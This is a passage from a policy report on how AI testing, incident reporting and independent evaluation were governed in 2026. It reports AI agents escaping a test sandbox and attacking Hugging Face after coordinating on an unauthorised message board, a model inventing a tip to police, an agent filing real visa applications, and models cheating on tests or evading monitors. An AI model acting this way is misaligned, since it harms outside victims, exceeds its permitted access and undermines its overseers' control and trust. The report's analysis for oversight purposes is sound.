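In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Department of Commerce.

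On 8 November, the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials who knew of the discussions and spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI, but said that Trump had formally established a Super Intelligence Force, had commissioned a report on AI risks from his science and technology advisers, and would ensure continued American leadership.

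None of these accounts shows that anyone altered a test result. The Associated Press quotes critics who fear that findings could be changed or toned down to suit the technology industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. More money would help, since its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. There are also good reasons to keep some results secret, particularly those on cyberattacks.

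The informality is more worrying than the reporting line. If a statute specified who could see CAISSI's findings and who could stop their publication, outsiders would at least know whom to blame for a missing report. Currently, they cannot tell whether CAISSI found nothing, found something too dangerous to publish, or found something awkward for a company the administration favours. Kydd's work on mediators suggested that outsiders should look for findings that go against a body's sponsor, but they cannot do this if the body publishes nothing.

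The FRONTIER Act would not remove the problem, because the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary who receives the reports, and the July text sets no fixed term for the post. European officials also answer to politicians, but the powers and fines in the AI Act do not depend on an informal arrangement.

OpenAI has lobbied to preserve the centre and increase its funding. A company that expects to pass the centre's tests has good reason to want a credible tester, because a pass is then more convincing. It may also prefer to deal with a small civilian office that needs its cooperation rather than a security agency that could delay a release.

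### When an honest number misleads

Even an independent tester with full access has to decide how to count the results. Suppose six of Alder's nineteen successful break-ins worked only because the model found the answers in the test's files. Alder could count those six as successes and report a success rate of 48%, count them as failures and report 33%, or leave them out and report 38%. An official who saw one of these numbers without the method would not know about the others.

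METR ran into this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours under a treatment in between.

The range is so wide partly because a moderate disagreement about scoring can change a time horizon greatly. The horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate is 50%, and that rate usually falls as tasks get longer. Suppose it falls by 10 percentage points each time the task length doubles. If counting cheats as successes raises the rate by 10 points at every length, the horizon doubles. The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is more than four doublings.

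The right figure depends on the purpose. An employer who wants the work done properly should look at the lowest. A regulator worried about dangerous abilities needs to consider the higher figures as well, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to do the task honestly. The cheating is also worth knowing about, since a model that breaks the rules of a test may break other rules.

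Even under a ban on false statements, a developer could give its regulator a figure of 11.3 hours and its investors 270, since both come from real calculations. The FRONTIER Act's words about false impressions might cover this, but a prosecutor would have to show that the developer knew it was misleading people. It would be simpler for the office that receives the reports to set the scoring rule in advance, or to ask for the result under each rule and the number of attempts that involved cheating.

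Testers also have to detect cheating. Sayash Kapoor, who researches how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that older methods would check only whether an agent had booked the right flight, and would miss a serious mistake made along the way. Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. A government that receives only the final score can't look for either problem, so the full record of each attempt may be more useful to it than a more precise score.

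## Incident and near-miss reporting

A full record of an agent's actions matters even more after an incident than after a test, because an incident is unplanned and may not be repeatable. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines incident reporting as a formal notice to a designated government body. The developer has to detect the incident and preserve the evidence before giving notice, and somebody has to investigate, fix the cause and share the lesson afterwards. Failures occurred at every stage in 2026.

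### From the event to the lesson

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false report through a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders, claiming to remember seeing someone who matched a description. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages. Anthropic had told it never to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited submitting forms. The police did not notice the tip because their spam filter caught it. A monitor that checked only for violations of Anthropic's instructions could easily have missed it.

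Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Anthropic therefore took 72 days to detect the tip and another nine to report it. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

OpenAI was similarly slow in Australia. One of its agents gained access to the government's Medicare portal on 18 June. OpenAI noticed in August and notified Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the breach and between 10 and 40 days after noticing it.

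Slow detection also lets a failure repeat. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. Between May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them, but Anthropic could have prevented the rest if it had caught the first.

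TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* counts roughly 30 reports of unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. About half of these actions reached an outside party. The article's writer, an executive at the security company Mitiga, thinks the true number is over 80, though such companies have an interest in a high count. Some cases came out only because independent researchers found them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The known delays probably understate the problem because they exclude incidents that nobody has found yet.

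The Hugging Face breach came to light much faster, mostly because the victim was a technology company that was watching its own systems. Few police departments or benefits agencies could have caught such an attack in days. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities when they broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, between 11 and 13 July. METR later found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, had swapped messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's technical report says the company realised on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

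A developer that detects an incident needs the original evidence. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop thought AI incidents would be hard to reproduce, because a model may respond differently under similar conditions. Rerunning the agent therefore can't replace the log of what it did. The victim's logs are especially valuable because the agent didn't write them. But if the victim deletes its access logs after 60 days and the developer first contacts it on day 84, the developer's account is the only one left.

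Investigations of AI incidents have depended on the developer's goodwill. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit, investigate the Hugging Face breach, but no law required it to. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI governance think tank GovAI, says such voluntary investigations produced concrete lessons, but their limited scope left important questions unanswered.

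A test is often easier to fix than a model. Anthropic stopped the automated process that had sent the Philadelphia tip and added a validation step for future tests. If the model's own tendencies are at fault, the developer has to retrain it, and a model penalised whenever a monitor catches it may just learn to avoid the monitor.

Companies can miss the lessons of each other's incidents. In another set of Anthropic incidents, a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left test machines connected to the internet, even though the models' instructions described an offline simulation. Any developer that hires an outside evaluator could make the same mistake, and could easily check for it after hearing about these incidents.

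### What the law makes developers report

California, New York and the EU all require frontier developers to report some incidents.

| Rule | What a developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen model weights or from loss of control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
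| New York's RAISE Act | Largely the same events | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" under the Act; under the Code, 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for serious cyber breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for most other cases |

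California officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's threshold, according to GovAI. That is probably because nobody was killed or injured, and the harm was far less than the 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage that the law uses to define a catastrophic risk. The only other clause that might have applied covers deception. The agents had got around OpenAI's controls, but officials would have needed to conclude that they did so by deceiving OpenAI, and that this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer makes that judgment first, so the state may never hear of an event that the developer decides doesn't qualify.

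OpenAI did notify EU authorities, and Herbosch found that EU rules covered this breach. GovAI notes that even when a developer reports an incident, the EU does not require an independent investigation, or require developers to share lessons routinely with the rest of the industry. California's emergency services office must publish an anonymised summary of the reports it receives, but only once a year.

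Shorter reporting deadlines would have a limited effect because the clock generally starts when the developer discovers the incident. If the Philadelphia tip had been reportable, a 72-hour deadline would have cut the 81-day delay by six days, and a 15-day deadline would not have cut it at all. A developer that monitors its agents badly also has more time before it must report. To shorten the 72 days that detection took, a regulator would have to set standards for monitoring, such as how soon a person or program must review an agent's log.

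### The federal guidance of October 2026

On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The document uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.

National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) defines a *control incident* as an event in which an agent takes a significant "uninstructed" action that breaches the stated or implied rules or safeguards keeping it to its task or under human oversight. It defines a *control near-miss* as an event that stopped short of this but posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

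These definitions cover much more than the state laws do, because they don't require anyone to be harmed. The Hugging Face breach plainly qualifies, and Hoefer thinks the visa applications look like control incidents too. The Philadelphia tip is a less clear case. Anthropic had not forbidden the model to submit forms, but the definition includes implicit policies, and it would be hard to argue that Anthropic had none against inventing evidence in a murder case.

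"Uninstructed" excludes actions that an attacker caused, for example by hiding commands in a webpage that the agent reads. Separating hacked agents from agents that depart from their task on their own is useful for research, because the two need different fixes. The distinction is less useful for deciding what to report, because a developer may need weeks to find out why an agent misbehaved, and the victim has the same damage to repair either way.

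Under the guidance, a developer should preserve the model's weights, intermediate versions from training, the environment the agent worked in, and its network logs, as far as an investigation needs them. It should also record the actions its controls blocked, which show what the agent was trying to do and may be the only trace of a near miss. Logs should be timestamped and tamper-resistant. People should verify the key facts, with cross-checks by AI models from a different family, presumably because closely related models may miss the same things.

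The guidance says that before restarting, the developer should confirm that the new controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying the agent's steps against them. It also recommends "training-safe recovery", which means fixing a model without reinforcing the bad behaviour or making it harder to detect.

The developer should then notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised and meet any legal reporting duties. It should also voluntarily send details of control incidents and near misses to CAISSI, the government's AI testing centre, and to a new security centre at the NSA. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that developers should tell the public as early as feasible, where appropriate.

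A TechRadar article objects that the guidance mainly addresses organisations that train or test agents, when none of the known victims was doing either at the time. This omission matters for evidence as well as fairness, because victims could check a developer's account only if they had kept their logs for months.

### What the White House has asked for

President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, on 4 October. Within days it told developers that they must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to remedy any harm. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted a charter in mid-October and put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, in charge of designing a reporting process.

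Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force. On 17 October he said that developers were responsible for what their products do. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the task force is considering mandatory reporting and has 120 days to make recommendations, which gives it until about 1 February 2027.

In November, Michael described progress on national standards for incident reports. The task force also began to offer incentives, though accounts differ on who would benefit. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic-language article that relays Bloomberg's reporting, says the task force urged agencies to encourage AI companies to report cyber incidents by limiting liability for them for 12 months. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability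 relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies whose defences an AI attack has overwhelmed. Under Geller's account, a bank hacked by an AI agent would get relief, but the agent's developer might not.

On 3 December, officials met the companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January. None of the milestones reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) concerns incident reporting. In early December, developers were therefore under an order to disclose immediately, but no form, threshold or penalty had been published.

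### How NASA collects near misses

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots had not heard about it.

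The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975 to spread such warnings. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which does aviation research but has no power over pilots, took over receiving the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System works as follows:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other worker describes an unsafe event and puts their name and contact details on a detachable strip.
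2. Analysts with aviation experience read the report and may phone the reporter for more detail.
3. If they see an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it, without naming the reporter.
4. NASA stamps the strip with the date, returns it to the reporter and keeps no copy. It also removes or blurs other details, such as exact dates, that could identify someone.
5. NASA adds reports to a public database and prints lessons from them in a monthly newsletter.

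FAA rules forbid the agency to use these reports against the people who file them. If the FAA learns of a violation in another way, such as from radar, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension when the pilot meets four conditions. The violation must have been inadvertent. It must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. The pilot must have filed the report within ten days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it, and can use the returned strip to prove the filing date.

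Accidents and crimes fall outside the programme altogether. If someone reports one, NASA passes the report on to the authorities with the reporter's name.

NASA receives about 100,000 reports a year and has received more than two million since 1976. It says it has never exposed the identity of anyone who filed one.

The reports are a poor way to count dangers, because people choose whether to file them. The offer of immunity attracts pilots who have broken a rule and think somebody may have noticed, so their mistakes are probably overrepresented relative to hazards that involve no rule-breaking. NASA also doesn't verify most of what people tell it. Reports can also increase while danger falls. If people report 30% of 1,000 near misses one year and half of 800 the next, the number of reports rises from 300 to 400. NASA's figures give a minimum for how often something happens, and the descriptions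 in the reports are more useful than the totals.

### Whether the system would suit AI

According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms from AI systems, aviation owes much of its safety record to archiving and analysing accidents and incidents. That practice surely helped, but better engines, radar and training arrived over the same decades, so it is hard to say how many lives the reporting saved by itself.

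An AI developer can fix its own test environment while its competitors keep running theirs with the same flaw, just as United warned only its own pilots before the TWA crash. AI agents produce detailed logs, so an AI near miss could leave much better evidence than a pilot's memory.

Removing names from reports would protect AI developers far less than it protects pilots. A report about an altitude error could come from any of several hundred thousand pilots, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and a few details about the test or the model would identify the one responsible. The organization receiving the report could remove those details, but other developers may need them to check their own systems. Promising that reports won't lead to penalties might work better than promising anonymity.

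Aviation and AI also differ in who reports. NASA protects individual workers, while AI laws mostly deal with companies, whose lawyers review reports before sending them. An engineer who saw a near miss might be more candid, but would risk losing a job rather than a licence, and immunity like the FAA's doesn't protect against retaliation by an employer. A system closer to aviation's would let engineers report directly to the body that collects reports, with legal protection from dismissal.

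The United States also lacks an obvious neutral body to receive reports. Neither CAISSI nor the NSA fines companies, but CAISSI has recently had to report informally to the White House. The task force designing the federal process is even less suited to the role. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that one of its leaders is Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which can take AI companies to court. Developers who send candid reports to the task force would be in much the same position as pilots in 1975, who were asked to report to the agency that could penalize them.

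Aviation offers little support for protecting a developer after a serious incident. NASA's system covers close calls and would treat an event like the Hugging Face breach as an accident or possibly a crime. AI has no equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency that investigates serious aviation accidents whether or not the airline wants it to.

Aviation requires investigation of accidents but relies on voluntary, confidential reports for most near misses. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) also favours combining mandatory and voluntary channels. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, treats whether reports should go to a regulator or another agency as one of the main design questions. A voluntary channel run outside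 the regulator would probably attract more near-miss reports, but the regulator could not act on patterns in reports it never saw. NASA deals with this by passing on the hazard without the reporter's name.

### GovAI's proposals

GovAI recommends seven changes to the state and EU rules:

1. Require developers to report near misses as well as incidents.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use.
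3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it, which took days after the Hugging Face breach.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours, to encourage early and candid reports.
7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and make sure that lessons reach the rest of the industry.

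Most of these address failures that the cases of 2026 made obvious. Compulsory reporting of near misses is more doubtful. A developer running agents for millions of hours might record thousands of events that arguably qualify, and it could bury the serious ones among trivial ones or interpret the definition so narrowly that hardly anything counted. The duty would also give developers another reason not to look hard for near misses. A regulator could reduce these problems by naming a few types that developers must always report, such as an agent reaching an outside network, and leaving the rest to voluntary reporting.

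### Candour and liability

The details that make an incident report useful can also hurt the company that writes it. Hoefer points out that a candid report may state what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers already knew, all of which a plaintiff or prosecutor would want to establish. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a non-profit, has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI says the case has no merit. The National Law Review article, by a lawyer, advises companies to have counsel direct their incident investigations where appropriate, to preserve legal privilege. That is sound advice for a company, but it could prevent other developers from seeing the frankest account of an incident.

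A safe harbour is meant to make developers less afraid to report incidents. Kolt and colleagues suggest protecting developers from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. The objection is that a careless developer could cause harm, report it and escape punishment. The strength of this objection depends on what the safe harbour covers and how likely the incident was to become known anyway.

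Suppose one of Alder's agents damages a hospital's records, and the hospital doesn't know whose agent it was. If Alder reports the incident, it will owe the hospital $30 million and the regulator a $20 million fine, for a total of $50 million. If Alder hides the incident, there is a 40% chance that the truth will come out anyway, and Alder would then owe another $30 million for the concealment, for a total of $80 million. Hiding the incident costs $32 million on average, which is less than the cost of reporting it, so Alder hides it.

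Now suppose the regulator waives the fine for companies that report promptly. Reporting then costs $30 million, so Alder reports. An incident costs Alder only slightly less than before, $30 million instead of $32 million, so it has almost as much reason to prevent one. The hospital is certain to receive its compensation, and the regulator learns what went wrong.

The objection would be right if the safe harbour also cancelled the hospital's claim, because an incident would then cost Alder nothing. It would also be right if the incident was very likely to come out. With a 90% chance of exposure, hiding would cost an average of $72 million, so Alder would report without any safe harbour, and waiving the fine would just give it $20 million. A victim that watches its own systems, as Hugging Face did, can make exposure that likely. A sensible safe harbour would therefore leave victims' claims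 alone and cover only incidents that the developer reports before someone else finds them.

The FAA's conditions deal with negligence in other ways, by excluding deliberate violations, accidents and recent offenders. Adapting them to AI would require a careful definition of "deliberate". No one at OpenAI told its agents to attack Hugging Face, but a developer that knowingly ran agents without the monitoring it had promised would have made a deliberate choice, even if it never intended the result.

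The law can also keep an accident report out of court without shielding the company from lawsuits. In American lawsuits over air crashes, neither side can use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report as evidence, but victims can still prove their case from other sources. A similar rule for AI would let investigators write frankly about causes while leaving the developer's logs available to a court. It would reassure companies less than immunity would, since a plaintiff who hears about a report learns which logs to ask for.

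Kolt and colleagues also suggest a kind of bond, in which developers pay a deposit before joining a voluntary reporting scheme and get it back in stages if they participate in good faith. This could accompany a safe harbour, so that a company that accepted the protection but withheld its worst incidents would risk losing its deposit, though someone would still have to discover what it had withheld.

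Safe harbours are easiest to justify for near misses. When a filter stops an agent from reaching an outside system, there is no victim whose legal claim a safe harbour would block, and outsiders have almost no chance of discovering the attempt themselves. A pilot scheme of the kind GovAI recommends could start with near misses and compare the number developers reported before and after they had protection, though a rise would not prove that agents had become more dangerous.

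## Independent evaluators inside and outside the companies

A rise in reported near misses could come from greater candour or from worse agents. Someone who read the developers' logs could tell which, but the logs belong to the developers. Independent evaluators are organisations, separate from both developers and government, that test models and check companies' claims about them. In 2026 several companies gave these evaluators much deeper access than before.

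### From a claim to evidence

Suppose Alder claims that its agents never left their test environment in July. An evaluator could check this in seven steps:

1. Alder and the evaluator agree on a scope, meaning the questions, dates and models that the work will cover.
2. Alder gives the evaluator access to logs, models and staff.
3. The evaluator searches the logs for escapes and reruns some of the tests.
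4. The evaluator drafts a report on what it found and what it could not check.
5. Alder reviews the draft, points out mistakes and perhaps disputes the wording.
6. Alder redacts trade secrets and details that would help an attacker.
7. The evaluator publishes the report, ideally with a note on what Alder removed.

Alder can influence the result without interfering with the test. If an agent escaped on 2 August but the evaluation covers only the period up to 31 July, the report will omit the escape. If Alder chooses which logs to hand over, the evaluator might honestly report no escapes because it never saw the runs in which they happened. Readers therefore need to know the terms of the evaluation as well as its findings.

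Evaluators do four main kinds of work, and each tends to miss something different.

| Kind of work | Main question | What it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-release testing | What can this model do? | Problems that appear only in longer or more varied use |
| Audit | Has the company met a standard, such as a law or its own safety framework? | Dangers that the standard does not mention |
| Incident investigation | What went wrong, and why? | Failures that nobody has noticed |
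| Embedded evaluation | What is happening inside the company? | Whatever the company keeps off limits |

METR has done most of these kinds of work. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, and in March 2026 it published a test of the systems that monitor Anthropic's own agents. On 19 May it published a pilot Frontier Risk Report, based on access to four companies' internal models in February and March. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people knowing.

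The report also documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR has since called on companies to log such cases systematically and investigate the worst in depth. It wants investigators to ask what "motives" drove an agent and how training produced them, and would like outsiders to run or at least review the investigations.

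### Six days at OpenAI

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face breach at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms and limits of their work in unusual detail.

The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions on 29 July. Most concerned what the agents did, how they reasoned, whether they worked together and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI requested the one about whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement left out how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and how well the company was investigating and fixing the problem. OpenAI also chose the dates covered, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the agents' continued intrusion into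 OpenAI's own systems after that period.

The investigators originally had two days on site, but got six because OpenAI invited them back twice in August after they raised questions about the data. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out in a draft that this set was incomplete, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts on the third visit, using a broader search for any agent that had used the main message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts.

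The extra transcripts and conversations changed what the investigators understood. For example, they had thought that "PHASEONE", a word the agents kept using, referred to a stage of a project. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the others' work.

METR also checked whether the larger set was complete. The investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The method takes little work and makes selective disclosure harder, since a company that held back awkward transcripts would not know which messages an evaluator would trace. But it depends on the company supplying a complete list of messages, and in this case OpenAI supplied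 both the messages and the transcripts.

The investigators could not question the model behind most of the attack or rerun its tests, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They spoke to nine of OpenAI's researchers in some depth.

The investigators also had far too much material to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents. The agents produced more than a thousand pages, often missed the most important findings, and made errors that the investigators didn't catch for some time. One error left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model had lied in its analysis. METR used about $400,000 of free computing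 credits from OpenAI. Investigators who need this much automated help have a strong reason to follow the federal guidance published in October, which recommends cross-checking with models from a different family.

The limited scope also meant that the public got an independent account of the agents' behaviour, from METR and Redwood, but only OpenAI's own account of why it had failed to stop them. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, outside advisers including the security company CrowdStrike validated key findings. But OpenAI had engaged those advisers, and METR neither saw the report before publication nor checked its claims.

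OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report. The investigators had quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning in a private version, but OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some numbers and technical details. In return, the investigators could describe the general terms of the work and state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions. They said it had not, except where the report noted otherwise.

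The evaluators also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments. They said in a footnote that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected their judgment when drafting, editing and agreeing to redactions. They stood by their findings and praised OpenAI for sharing data. They deserve credit for the admission, but readers can't correct for the effect because they don't know which passages would otherwise have been harsher. METR was not paid for the work, yet this concern still influenced the report, so refusing a company's money does not make an evaluator fully independent of it.

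### Promises of a desk inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed evaluators in the company. An embedded evaluator can watch a model's training and talk to the staff who make decisions about it, unlike an investigator who arrives after something has gone wrong. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match the commitment.

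Later that month, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement with four safety measures, including independent evaluation. The accord does not specify how evaluators should work, who should choose them or what they may publish.

More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter asking for evaluators to have broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the signatories also argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

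Anthropic's first choice, the consulting company Accenture, did not meet that condition. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Tom's Guide notes that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and that the two companies had announced a joint business group in December 2025. If an evaluator in this position writes a damaging report, it could lose its fee and its parent company could lose other business. Anthropic acknowledged that the industry had not settled standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding, and said it was discussing pilots with non-profits that would cover their own costs.

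Non-profits have personal ties to the companies instead. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported in September that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face breach was married to Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR said he joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work for METR. Such ties are hard to avoid because the field is small and many of the people who know how to assess a frontier model have worked for a company that builds them. Some White House officials and AI executives still consider the existing evaluators too close to the companies.

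### The dispute over editorial control

In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking considerable control over what embedded evaluators could publish. It cited two people familiar with the talks, who said that as of 5 October the companies were still asking for strict editorial control. By 8 October, talks between Anthropic and some evaluators had apparently progressed.

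Anthropic and OpenAI both disputed parts of this description. Anthropic said it did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. With new evaluators, Anthropic reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

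The companies worried that evaluators might carry secrets to competitors. Reuters reports that they discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second measure would protect secrets but make companies harder to compare, since fewer people would have seen how two of them handled the same problem.

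A right to approve reports is much broader than a right to redact secrets. Suppose an evaluator finds that Alder's monitor missed 30% of the dangerous actions in a test. If Alder could only redact secrets, it could remove the description of how the monitor works, but the 30% figure would stay in the report. If Alder had a right of approval, it could block the report until the evaluator changed "missed 30%" to "caught most". Anthropic's distinction between old and new evaluators therefore matters a good deal, because new evaluators have less reputation to lose and are less able to refuse such a change.

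### What the agreements allow

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and talking to Hugging Face. It said evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the METR team has six people with company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

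OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors.

| Assessor | What it will study at OpenAI | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and how well its monitoring works | METR sets priorities within the agreed run and access |
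| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

Apollo has disclosed the most about its terms. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo says that OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls this right to describe the conditions and limits of Apollo's work "meta-transparency".

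A stricter rule covers what employees say. Suppose an OpenAI engineer told Apollo that a monitor had been off for a week. Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally attested to it or Apollo could establish it independently, for example from logs. If OpenAI declined to attest, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited the conclusions.

This rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but it weakens one of the main advantages of working inside a company, which is hearing from employees, who often know about problems that left no record. OpenAI would also have reason to refuse to attest to something true, because a formal admission could help anyone suing it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California had just sued the company, citing the Hugging Face breach and dozens of other incidents. A refusal to attest would therefore be a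 weaker sign of bad news than if an admission carried no legal risk.

Critics say the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of an assessment team and choose which employees the team meets. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the article's criticism rests on terms that the companies themselves published. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's first assessment would be narrower than one METR had proposed in October. Under that proposal, investigators would ideally have had about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Mowshowitz welcomes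 the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily, but agrees that OpenAI has not delivered employee-level access.

Letting a company choose interviewees is probably more damaging than letting it vet the people who will see its secrets. The company has legitimate reasons for vetting, and an evaluator can publicly object if the company rejects someone without cause. But if managers pick the interviewees, an evaluator may never learn who would have given a different account. Letting the evaluator draw some names at random from the staff list would reduce this problem without giving it any additional documents.

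### A conclusion without its evidence

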